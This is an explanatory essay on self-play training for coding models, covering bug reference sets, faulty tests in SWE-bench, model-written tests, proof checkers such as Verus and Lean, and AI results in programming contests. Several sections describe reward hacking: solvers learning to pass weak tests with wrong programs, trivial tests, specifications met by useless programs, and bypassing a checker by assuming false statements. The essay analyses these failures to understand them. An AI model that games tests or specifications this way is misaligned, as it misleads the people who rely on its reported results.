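Ten times as many original repository issues made the solver slightly better at repairing repositories but no better at a wider range of command-line work. With 101, 400 and 1,000 issues, SWE-growth levelled off at 32.0%, 32.6% and 33.3%. On TerminalBench 2.1, which tests that wider range, the scores were 17.5%, 17.7% and 16.1%.

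### Who sets the direction

Needing a reference set may be a minor limitation, since the set can be small. Fifty bugs were enough to help, and *CompassPlay* steered its proposer with 32 mathematics problems. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) guided self-play with 146 contest problems that its model had never solved. The proposer sees one of these problems and writes an easier version, then writes a harder variant of that version without seeing the original again. This improved the chance of solving a LiveCodeBench problem within 20 attempts by 2.5% over unguided self-play, and performed about as well as training directly on real problems. The model also learned to solve a few of the 146.

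People don't have to write all the reference bugs. Two of the four sources in BugSourceBench were failed attempts by language models, and coding assistants produce such failed attempts during ordinary work. People still have to supply the tasks and tests, but much of the collection could be automated.

The choice of outside material also affects which bugs the model gets better at repairing. With only human-made references, Choi and colleagues' model repaired 67.5% of human bugs, 11.8% of Qwen's errors and 11.0% of gpt-oss's. With only language-model errors as references, it repaired slightly fewer human bugs (65.4%) but more of Qwen's errors (13.4%) and gpt-oss's (17.3%).

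*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows a clearer version of this in general reasoning. Its proposer writes questions from documents that the solver cannot see. When the documents were about mathematics, the model averaged 53.4% on mathematics and 29.8% on general reasoning. With documents on general subjects, it averaged 44.4% and 37.0%. The proposer had the same reward for difficulty in both cases. Self-play can adjust how hard the tasks are, but on this evidence, which skills improve depends largely on the outside material.

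That does not by itself undermine the comparison with Go. People chose Go for AlphaGo Zero, and nobody considers this a flaw in its self-play. But they had to choose only once, because the rules never changed and every game was practice at Go itself. A reference set of bugs covers only part of what programmers do, and it goes out of date as languages, libraries and coding assistants change.

A small reference set may also become less useful as training continues. Xiao and colleagues steer their proposer much as *CompassPlay* does, with a trusted set of outside tasks. Their system, Socratic-SWE, went from 42.6% to 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified in three rounds, but two more rounds brought it only to 52.0%. Their version of Self-play SWE-RL levelled off at 48.0%. They attribute the slowdown to the fixed collection of repositories, which left fewer new weaknesses to practise on. A reference set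 that takes little work to set up can therefore still need continuing work.

Making every generated bug resemble past ones could leave a model unprepared for unusual ones. KataGo lost games involving rings of stones because such rings seldom mattered in ordinary play, and rewarding ordinary-looking positions would have made them even rarer in its training. A model that works on software exposed to attackers needs practice on strange inputs and unlikely mistakes. A developer would probably want to train it on realistic bugs for everyday work, search separately for unusual weaknesses, and test it on both.

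A model could become far better than any programmer at repairing software and still rely on users' bug reports to learn which repairs they need. A report identifies a problem, but it doesn't limit how well or how quickly the model can solve it. The model's practice would then depend on a steady supply of reports, which AlphaGo Zero never needed.

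## Wrong verdicts from tests, and proof checkers as a replacement

Self-play can drift away from useful tasks even with a perfect verifier, and in coding the verifier often makes mistakes. A test suite can accept a wrong program or reject a correct one, whereas under the formal rules of Go, a lost game is never scored as a win.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong verdict. A function has to decide whether a number is prime, and the only test checks that it returns True for 3. The program `return n == 3` passes and gets the same reward as a correct program, so training makes both more likely.

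### Why errors matter most on hard tasks

Suppose that a fraction p of a model's attempts at a task is right. Right attempts always pass the tests, and wrong ones pass with probability f. The share of passing attempts that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the tests accept 5% of wrong attempts, 1,000 attempts at a task turn out like this:

| Chance of a right attempt, p | Right | Wrong but accepted | Share of passing attempts that are right |
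|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 25 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 50 | 17% |

The tests are equally good in all three rows, but the hardest task has so few correct attempts that accepted wrong attempts outnumber them five to one. To bring the correct share of accepted attempts back up to 95%, the tests could accept only about one wrong attempt in 1,900.

This is awkward for self-play, which seeks out hard tasks. The proposer also sees only how often attempts pass, so it can mistake an impossible task for a hard one. At f = 5%, the solver has a 34% chance of passing an impossible task at least once in eight attempts. Under Absolute Zero's reward formula, such a task would earn the proposer 0.29 on average, more than the 0.25 for a task that the solver gets right three times in four. (Absolute Zero itself mostly avoids this problem because Python supplies the right answers.)

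The formula treats each wrong attempt as a roll of the dice, but a fixed test suite accepts the same wrong programs every time. A model can therefore learn to write them. Take the hardest task in the table, and suppose that each round of training raises the probability of every passing program by the same factor. The ratio of right programs to accepted mistakes stays the same while the rejected programs disappear:

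| Stage of training | Right | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| Half of attempts pass | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| All attempts pass | 17% | 83% | 0% |

After training, 17% of the model's programs are correct, up from 1%. But all its programs now pass the tests, most of them by exploiting a gap in the tests. Group-relative training cannot correct this, because every attempt now gets the same reward. The tests accepted 5% of wrong programs at the start and accept all of them at the end, so a false-positive rate measured before training may be far too low afterwards.

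The ratio can change during real training. Practice on easier tasks can make correct solutions to the hard one more likely. But a trick such as recognising common test inputs can earn rewards on many tasks, while a correct algorithm may help with only a few. Wilf and colleagues argue that solvers exploit imperfect verifiers and that the errors spread through later rounds, but they did not measure this.

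When tests reject a correct program, training treats it as a failure and makes it less likely. These rejections also lower the share of correct programs among those that pass. At p = 0.2, if the tests reject half of the correct attempts, that share falls from 83% to 71%.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the source of many results on software agents, shows how hard it is to get tests right. Each problem comes from an issue that programmers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A repair has to pass the tests that the original fix made pass, without breaking any that already passed. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

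OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 (59.4%). By that count, at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are seriously flawed.

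In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one description asks for a tool called pylint to use Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that the description did not ask for. One description from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault in a function, but the original change fixed three, and the tests check all three.

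GPT-5.2 still solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In a problem from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't mention. The model's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. Training on this test would reward a model for remembering the original change and penalise one that solved the stated problem on its own.

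These flaws mostly cause tests to reject correct programs. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examines the programs that tests accept. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI repairs and 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human repairs, and METR used this figure as its baseline to allow for their inconsistency. After that adjustment, the maintainers would still have turned down about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests.

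Half is too high an estimate of the false-positive rate, because the maintainers rejected some working repairs for being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others for failing to fix the issue or for breaking other code. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after a review. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. But a training loop that rewards any repair that passes the tests would have rewarded all the rejected repairs, including those that did not work.

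METR also had maintainers review repairs that had failed the tests, and they found a valid repair for only one of 27 problems. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct program, while METR counted actual repairs that the tests had wrongly rejected. OpenAI's examples also came from pylint, SymPy and Django, none of which were among METR's three projects.

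OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found that 4.1% of all tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair, while human engineers put the figure at 9.4%. These are shares of tasks, so they can't be used as estimates of f, the share of wrong programs that pass, which also depends on whether the model exploits the weak tests. It might never do so, or it might learn to do so in every one of those tasks.

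Better models can also help find bad tests. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, agents ran the tests, read the repositories and studied how other models had failed, which would once have taken people too long at this scale. Tests may therefore improve along with the models that train on them. But the engineers still found more faults than the agents, and self-play needs tests for far more tasks than people can review.

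### When the model writes the tests

A model that writes its own tests doesn't need people to supply them, but it can make the same mistake in a program and its test. Suppose it gets the year 1900 wrong in 10% of its leap-year programs and in 10% of its tests. If these mistakes are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time and both are right 81% of the time, so about 1% of the pairs that agree are wrong. If the mistakes always occur together, the program and the test always agree, and 10% of the pairs are wrong.

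Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, tried this with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Their system, Sol-Ver, works in rounds:

1. The model writes programming problems based on snippets of public code, about 103,000 in all.
2. For each problem, it writes several programs and a set of test inputs. It predicts the right output for each input several times and keeps the most common answer.
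3. If at least one program passes all the tests, the system treats that program and the tests as correct.
4. The model trains to imitate the programs and tests that agreed, then to prefer them to ones that did not.

In the first round, the model produced an agreeing program and set of tests for only 45% of the examples. After three rounds, it had improved at both jobs:

| | MBPP, before | MBPP, after | LiveCodeBench, before | LiveCodeBench, after |
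|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that were right | 38.6% | 41.0% | 18.2% | 27.2% |
| Test outputs that were right | 42.7% | 51.8% | 20.1% | 41.5% |
| Wrong programs that the tests accepted | 12.8% | 9.6% | 20.8% | 18.6% |

On LiveCodeBench, the model became twice as good at predicting the right output for a test, but its tests were only slightly better at catching wrong programs. A correct test can still miss a program's mistake, as the three original leap-year tests did. If 27% of programs are right and the tests accept 18.6% of the wrong ones (f), only about two thirds of the accepted programs would be right, even if the tests never rejected a right one.

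Training did improve the model's answers, as in a problem where a function has to convert seconds into whole minutes. For a test with 3,781 seconds, the model answered 3 minutes in the first round, 61 in the second, and 63, which is correct, in the third.

Unreliable tests can do more harm than good. Before training, Lin and colleagues had the model write several programs for each MBPP problem and pick one using its own tests. Accuracy fell from 38.6% to 35.0%. They also tried loosening the rule for preference training so that the preferred program only had to pass some of the tests. This doubled the number of training examples, but the MBPP score was 36.0%, compared with 40.8% under the strict rule.

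*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a program, write tests for it, run them and revise the program. Training uses about 11,000 contest problems with known correct solutions, and a test runs on the model's program only if the known solution passes it. After training, the model relies on its own tests without this check.

During training, the share of the model's tests that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. In the main experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model's first attempts on LiveCodeBench were right 36.9% of the time, about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning (36.5%). Up to 19 rounds of testing and revising raised this to 42.4%, although the model had never had more than three rounds in training. Revision made only 0.18% of correct programs incorrect. The self-written tests clearly helped, but the model learned to write them from problems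 that people had already solved.

ReVeal rewards a test if the known solution passes it. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this kind of reward encourages trivial tests. For example, a leap-year test that only tries 2024 would be rewarded. That paper instead rewards tests that distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, but it uses trusted tests to decide which programs are correct. ReVeal's tests cannot all have been trivial, because its later revisions helped so much, but the tests' 90% accuracy does not show how many bugs they catch.

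Researchers can also look for shared mistakes without trusted answers. *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which a program must decide whether swapping numbers within list A can make each one no larger than the number in the same position in list B. In one test, A contained a number far larger than anything in B, so the correct answer was no. The model that wrote the test gave the answer as yes, so a faulty program that also answered yes passed, and a correct program would have failed.

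CoSPlay runs every program against every test and looks for tests that only a few programs pass, since such a test may contain the same mistake as the programs that pass it. It asks the model to replace the most suspicious test. In the example, the new test had the right answer and caught the faulty program. CoSPlay also repairs programs, using a test that most of the other programs pass. If several programs still tie for first place, it runs them on new inputs and picks one from the largest group that gives the same outputs.

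With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, CoSPlay raised the average share of problems solved from 22.1% to 33.2%, and the share of correct tests from 14.6% to 78.3%, without changing the model's parameters. Besides comparing programs and tests, CoSPlay has the model plan varied solutions and aim tests at the likely mistakes in each plan. It keeps a test only if the model mostly gives the same answer when working out the expected output several times.

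The method assumes that correct programs agree with one another and that incorrect ones fail in different ways. This is often true of complicated programs, but not when many programs share a popular misconception. If seven of ten leap-year programs use the "divisible by 4" rule, they form the largest group, and a correct test that 1900 is not a leap year looks suspicious because only three programs pass it. Two copies of KataGo also shared a mistake, about rings of stones, but KataGo still lost under the rules of Go when an adversary exploited it. If a model writes both the programs and the tests, there may be no independent check to reveal the mistake.

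### Proving that a program is right

*Formal verification* replaces a sample of tests with a mathematical proof that covers every permitted input. It has three parts, which a program for sorting a list of numbers can illustrate.

The specification for sorting has two conditions:

- For any two positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j].
- Every number occurs as often in the output as in the input.

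The proof shows that the program meets these conditions. Suppose the program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its proper place among those it has already handled. The proof relies on a *loop invariant*, a claim that stays true throughout. Here the invariant is that after k steps, the first k numbers are in order and the list still contains the same numbers as at the start. This is true after one step, because a single number is always in order. If it is true after k steps, inserting the next number in the right place makes it true after k + 1. When k reaches the length of the list, the whole list is in order and contains the same numbers as at the start.

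A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof. A test such as `sort([3,2,2,1]) == [1,2,2,3]` covers one list, while a proof that `sort` is correct covers lists of any length.

A sound checker gives coding its closest equivalent to the exact results of Go. It makes f zero in the earlier formula, as long as "right" means "meets the specification". Every accepted program is then right, even if the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts.

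A sound checker can still reject correct programs, because Turing's proof means it cannot decide every case. In practice, a checker may reject a correct sorting program because the programmer left out the loop invariant. Because the checker is sound, the programs it accepts are reliable training examples, but training on them favours programs that are easy to prove correct.

The training system also has to block ways around the checker. For example, some checkers let programmers assume a statement without proof while they work on something else. If a model is allowed to assume a false statement, it can prove anything.

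### Propose, Solve, Verify

Wilf and colleagues built self-play around such a checker. They used Verus, which adds specifications and proofs to the programming language Rust. Verus translates a program and its specification into logical statements, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. Each round has four steps:

1. The solver attempts every specification in the collection ten times, writing both a program and the hints needed to prove it correct.
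2. Verus checks the attempts.
3. The system retrains the original model on up to one accepted solution for each specification, which gives it the next solver.
4. The proposer sees 12 specifications labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible, according to how often the solver succeeded. It writes new ones at each level, and those that are well formed join the collection.

Rejected programs do not count against the solver, because some of them may be correct. The proposer adapts only through the examples in its prompt, and its parameters do not change.

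The model was the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. Wilf and colleagues compared their system with AlphaVerus, which prompts a model with 50 examples, and with a model that trained on its own accepted solutions but never received new tasks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt. "Dafny" is a set of 274 specifications translated from another verification language. MBPP (78 problems) and HumanEval (85 problems) are versions of the Python benchmarks of the same names, with formal specifications.

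| Tested on | Practice began with | AlphaVerus | No new tasks | Propose, Solve, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Dafny | 6.5 | 11.0 | 25.3 |
| HumanEval | Dafny | 7.2 | 11.0 | 16.2 |
| Dafny | Dafny | 24.1 | 34.5 | 65.6 |
| MBPP | MBPP | 6.5 | 3.8 | 36.8 |
| HumanEval | HumanEval | 7.2 | 5.6 | 19.1 |

The top two rows are the best test of general skill, because the model had not practised on those benchmarks. In the other rows, it had practised on the specifications used in the test, though it never saw a human solution. The paper's headline gain of "up to 9.6x" comes from the fourth row and is measured against the baseline without new tasks, which did worse there than simple prompting. The gain over AlphaVerus in that row is still 5.7-fold.

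Self-play also raised the share of Dafny problems the model solved within ten attempts to 80%, compared with 63% for either baseline.

The score on the Dafny problems rose from 59.5% to 74.3% as the team increased the number of new specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000, the most it tried. But a perfect verifier does not ensure that the tasks teach skills that are useful for other problems. When practice began with Dafny, the same increase raised the MBPP score from 21.8% to 32.0% but left the HumanEval score at about 14%.

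Spreading the tasks over several rounds also helped. The score on the Dafny problems was 21.0% with a thousand new specifications in a single round and 42.3% with the same number over five rounds. The proposer could adapt between rounds, but the solver also got more chances to retry old tasks, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

Wilf and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time:

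| Version | Dafny | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| No difficulty labels | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
| Same examples in every prompt | 55.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 |
| No checking of solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |

Checking solutions mattered far more than anything else. But the version without checking trained on every attempt, including failures, so the comparison does not show how much better proofs are than tests. A version with a good test suite might have come close to the full system, but these results don't show whether it would. That comparison matters most for choosing between tests and proofs.

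The difficulty labels added much less, in line with the small benefit from training the proposer in Absolute Zero. The proposer also controlled difficulty only loosely. The solver passed 55% of its attempts at tasks meant to be easy and 36% at tasks meant to be hard.

These results come from experiments on short functions, using a small model trained for about a day on eight GPUs. They show that self-play with a proof checker works at that scale. The scores were still rising when the experiments ended, so the results do not show where the gains would stop.

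### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton use as their main example, trained with a proof checker on a much larger scale. It was built to prove mathematical theorems in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

A proof in Lean is much like a single-player game. The position is the list of statements still to prove. A move is a short command, called a *tactic*, that simplifies one of the statements or splits it into parts. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, which encourages short proofs. A network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a tree search adapted from AlphaZero's uses these outputs to explore possible proofs. Lean shows what remains to be proved after each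 tactic, so the search can evaluate a partial proof, whereas a half-written program usually gives much less information.

AlphaProof started with a network trained on text, code and about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. It also needed a supply of problems, because no single starting position leads to all of mathematics. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, often producing several versions of the same problem.

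Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn from them because it tried to either prove or disprove each statement. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that every even number greater than 2 has some property, and the translation leaves out "greater than 2". If the property fails for 2, the translated statement is false, and disproving it is useful practice. Lean checks proofs of the translated statement, so its verdict is right for that statement even if the original problem was different.

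At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. One of these was the hardest problem that year, which only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was at the silver-medal level. AlphaProof took two to three days for each solution, generating variants of the problem and training on those as well.

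AlphaProof kept improving with more computing power, but the gains required very large increases. On earlier Olympiad problems, it solved 33.2% with two minutes on one TPU per problem. It solved 58.3% with 500 TPU-days per problem, including training on variants, so a gain of 25 percentage points took 360,000 times as much computing.

AlphaProof is good evidence that AlphaZero's method works outside board games when the verifier is exact. But the supply of tasks remained a limit, because AlphaProof had proved or disproved most of its 80 million statements by the end of the main training run. Proof checkers also can't invent concepts or judge which are interesting. Hubert and colleagues point out that research mathematics requires people to do both, while contest problems use a fixed stock of concepts.

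### A correct proof of the wrong thing

A proof checker certifies only that a program meets its specification. Suppose a specification for sorting requires the output to be in order but does not require it to contain the same elements as the input. The checker would then accept a valid proof for a useless program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order.

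Small omissions like this are easy to make. Wilf and colleagues' specification for finding the largest number in a list requires that no number in the list exceed the result and that the result appear in the list. Without the second requirement, a function could satisfy the specification by always returning the largest number the computer can store. The leap-year mistake can also occur in the specification instead of the tests. If the specification defines a leap year as any year divisible by 4, the faulty function can be proved to meet it for every year.

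A proof checker can therefore still accept programs that don't do what somebody wanted, and the earlier calculation applies again. Suppose the sorting specification lacks its second condition, and a model writes a sorting program with a valid proof in 1% of attempts and a program that returns an empty list, also with a valid proof, in 20%. Only about one in 21 accepted programs sorts. Useless programs are often much easier to prove correct than useful ones, so training may well favour them.

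Testing a specification can catch some of these gaps. Someone who knows that sorting 3, 2, 2, 1 should give 1, 2, 2, 3 can check whether the specification allows that output and rules out an empty list, which would expose the missing condition. But people draw these examples from the same kind of knowledge they use to write ordinary tests, so the examples can miss the same unusual cases.

There is little evidence on how well current models write specifications. In Propose, Solve, Verify, only 47.7% of the proposer's distinct specifications were well formed, and the check did not cover whether they described anything useful. This may not matter much in training, since a model can still learn to write proofs from an odd specification, but it matters a great deal when the model writes a specification for a program that people will use.

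AlphaProof's translations are a better measure because people had already stated the problems in words. Before the 2024 Olympiad, its translator correctly translated 60% of 50 Olympiad problems into Lean, and 64% of 50 problems from the Putnam, a contest for university students. On the Olympiad problems, it got 81% right in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. These figures include help from majority voting, syntax checks and quick attempts to prove or disprove each statement. For the 2024 Olympiad itself, experts translated the problems by hand.

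Both results come from old models, and the newest models would probably do much better. But improvement is harder to measure for translations than for proofs, because no checker can compare a formal statement with what a person meant. A panel of about three Lean experts therefore judged AlphaProof's translations. The team also trained the translator by having AlphaProof try to prove that a new translation was equivalent to a correct one, but this works only when experts have already written the correct translation.

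Formal verification can still save people a lot of work. The specification for sorting is two lines long and the same for every sorting program, however complicated, so a person only has to get it right once. Programmers have verified some large systems, including CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine instructions. Hubert and colleagues note that such projects usually take much expert labour, which AI could reduce.

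A compiler is relatively easy to specify, because a precise definition of the language already settles most of what it has to do. A payroll program has to follow tax law, employment contracts and company policy, so its specification could be nearly as complicated as the program. Some of the faults that METR's maintainers found, such as long-winded code, are also hard to express in logic. Even for requirements that can be expressed in logic, a model could become extremely good at writing programs and proofs while people still had to decide what the programs should do. Deciding that takes much less work when a program already exists, since its behaviour can serve as the specification for a new version.

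## Programming contests and rebuilt programs

Payroll software is hard to specify, but the organisers of a programming contest can state each problem briefly. They write hidden tests, and a computer scores every entry against them. Contests are probably the kind of ordinary programming most like Go, and AI systems now beat the best human contestants.

### How contests score programs

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the two main student contests. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, has six problems worth up to 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks with different limits on the input, so a slow program that handles only small inputs still earns some points. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. At the International Collegiate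 Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours, and a program earns nothing unless it passes every hidden test.

The Japanese company AtCoder holds yearly finals for about a dozen of the world's best contestants in each of two divisions. In the algorithm division, a program must compute exact answers quickly. The heuristic division has a single open-ended problem, and the score depends on how good the program's answers are. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the ranking during the contest is provisional. The organisers then run each contestant's last submission on new inputs, so there is no advantage in tuning a program to the earlier inputs.

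### From just below bronze to first place

| Contest | System | Result | Human contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI | 213 of 600 points | about half did better |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | OpenAI | second place | one did better |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | gold-medal level | five of 330 did better |
| ICPC finals, September 2025 | Google | 10 of 12 problems | best team solved 11 |
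| ICPC finals, September 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | best team solved 11 |
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2026 | OpenAI | first place | none did better |
| AtCoder algorithm final, July 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 of 8,300 points | runner-up scored 4,300 |
| IOI 2026, August | NVIDIA | 535.4 of 600 points | best contestant scored 498.27 |

OpenAI's 2024 system, o1-ioi, reached gold-medal level only with far more submissions than the contest rules allow. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that it scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362 with 10,000. A gold medal required about 360. A later model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions per problem, without the strategy engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi.

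In the 2025 heuristic final, which OpenAI sponsored, the company's model worked for ten hours without human help, under the same rules as the contestants. It led for most of that time, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it near the end, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

At the ICPC finals two months later, OpenAI's system, which combined GPT-5 with an experimental model, solved 11 problems on the first submission each and needed nine submissions for the hardest problem. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI researchers as saying that the models could run code but had no internet access, and that the company had not trained any model specifically for the contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI said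 it had competed under the same conditions as the students. But a comment on a forum post by jonathanirvings quotes a statement that OpenAI "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", so the number of problems solved is more informative than a comparison of speed or resources.

Google's system competed remotely, starting ten minutes after the students. It worked out how to fill a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible through a network of adjustable ducts, a problem that no human team solved. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, explain that the system gave each reservoir a priority. It then used the minimax theorem, which underlies self-play in Go, to reduce the problem to a search for the right priorities. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not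 examine the system itself.

By July 2026, OpenAI's system was well ahead of the humans in the AtCoder finals. It solved all five problems in the seven-hour algorithm final, including two that no human finalist solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system had no internet access and combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program that let it use more computing during the contest. One of the hardest problems took it about three hours. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev said the system could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

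The organisers of the heuristic final chose a problem meant to favour human contestants, but OpenAI still won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The result therefore doesn't show who would win with more time. On another AtCoder problem, Liu and colleagues found that the best contestants overtook agents running GPT-5.6 Sol after several days.

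NVIDIA ran its system during the 2026 IOI, before the problems became public. The system followed the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but it used up to 760 GPUs. The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it. The system scored 37 points more than the top contestant, Xu Qiwen of China. Ficek and colleagues later ran a simpler version five times, and its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. The system therefore usually beats Xu's score, but at least one of those runs scored just below it.

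### How NVIDIA trained its system

Of these systems, NVIDIA's has the most fully documented training. Ficek and colleagues started with 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from online practice sites, each with tests and solutions known to be correct. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write out its reasoning and solutions, and trained two NVIDIA models to imitate them. The smaller model, Nano, has 30 billion parameters and learned from 1.2 million examples. The larger one, Ultra, has 550 billion parameters and learned from about 478,000 examples.

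Only Nano then went through reinforcement learning on contest problems, because training Ultra this way would have cost too much. A program received a reward of 1 if it earned full marks and 0 otherwise. The table shows how the scores on the 2025 IOI problems rose. A gold medal that year required 438.3 points.

| Stage | Nano | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training, one attempt | 130 | 273 |
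| After imitation, one attempt | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 | – |
| With repeated generation and correction | 468 | 502 |

Reinforcement learning added only 11 of the 338 points that Nano gained, but this understates its importance to the whole system. Ultra started from a version that had already gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the models that wrote the examples had probably learned much of their skill that way too. The run also lasted only 39 steps, and each answer could be up to 255,000 tokens long but earned only one reward, at the end.

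Reliable tests were scarce even for contest problems. Ficek and colleagues found only about 4,000 of the 22,000 problems with tests reliable enough for reinforcement learning. They dropped several hundred more because the tests took too long to run.

Most of Ultra's gain came from a procedure called GenCorrect, which the system uses during the contest. It has up to five rounds:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem.
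2. The system groups similar programs together and picks one from each of ten groups, so that the submissions differ.
3. It submits those ten and receives a score for each subtask.
4. The model sees the best score so far on each subtask, along with three earlier programs, and writes a new batch.

Suppose a problem has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points. One program solves only the first subtask and another solves only the second. The IOI counts the best result on each subtask, so the two programs together score 50, and the next batch can concentrate on the third subtask.

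Over five rounds this raised Ultra's average on the 2025 IOI problems from 344 to 502. On the ICPC problems, the number solved rose only from 9.0 to 9.6, with no gain after the second round. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the ICPC's pass-or-fail verdicts give the model less information. That seems likely, though the remaining problems may also have been too hard for it.

For the live contest, the team trained Ultra on solutions from another model, GLM-5.2, and stored its parameters less precisely so that it ran 3.7 times as fast. This lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but allowed many more attempts. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, code to generate 100 test inputs, and a script to rank the programs on those inputs. The system then submitted the top ten. In total, it could write up to 1,800 programs per problem and submit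 50.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, NVIDIA's model did not learn from the best of these attempts, because its parameters stayed fixed during the contest.

### People wrote the problems

If the argument from Go is right, AI systems should surpass the best programmers at tasks where a computer can check the result, and in contests they have. Contests reward speed and a particular kind of cleverness, and the AI systems had far more computing power than the human contestants. Still, the systems solved several problems that no human contestant solved within the time limit.

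These results don't show that self-play was responsible. NVIDIA's models trained on problems people had written, with tests people had checked against known solutions. Lin and Cheng say that Google used reinforcement learning on some of the hardest problems programmers have faced, but they don't mention tasks that the model created for itself. OpenAI has said little about how it trained the systems that won, and it may have used self-play.

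NVIDIA's approach is closer to the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which started from human games, than to AlphaGo Zero. For two decades, contest organisers acted as the proposer, supplying new problems at many levels of difficulty. The practice problems drifted little from the final test because they came from the same kinds of contest.

The supply of problems hard enough for the strongest systems is now running short. Minaiev said that OpenAI's system typically solved everything from earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour. It can learn little more from such problems, and a perfect score can't show further progress. People could write harder problems, but they usually need a correct solution of their own to produce the tests. Models could help with that, but they might make the same mistake in the solution and the tests. Heuristic problems avoid part of this difficulty, because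 organisers can score an answer without knowing the best one.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Larger programs seldom come with tests as thorough as those in contests. But when the task is to copy an existing program, anyone can run the original on a new input to see what the copy should do. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR and launched in June 2026, uses existing programs in this way.

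A model has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original any number of times, but it has no internet access. The 25 programs include file utilities, biology tools, compression software and programming language interpreters. Since the model can't translate the code piece by piece, it has to work out a structure for the whole program.

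The copy passes only if its output exactly matches the original's on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so a model can't pass just by writing a table of the right output for each test input. The copy is scored on a separate system that doesn't contain the original, so it can't pass by running the original. Epoch AI also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded.

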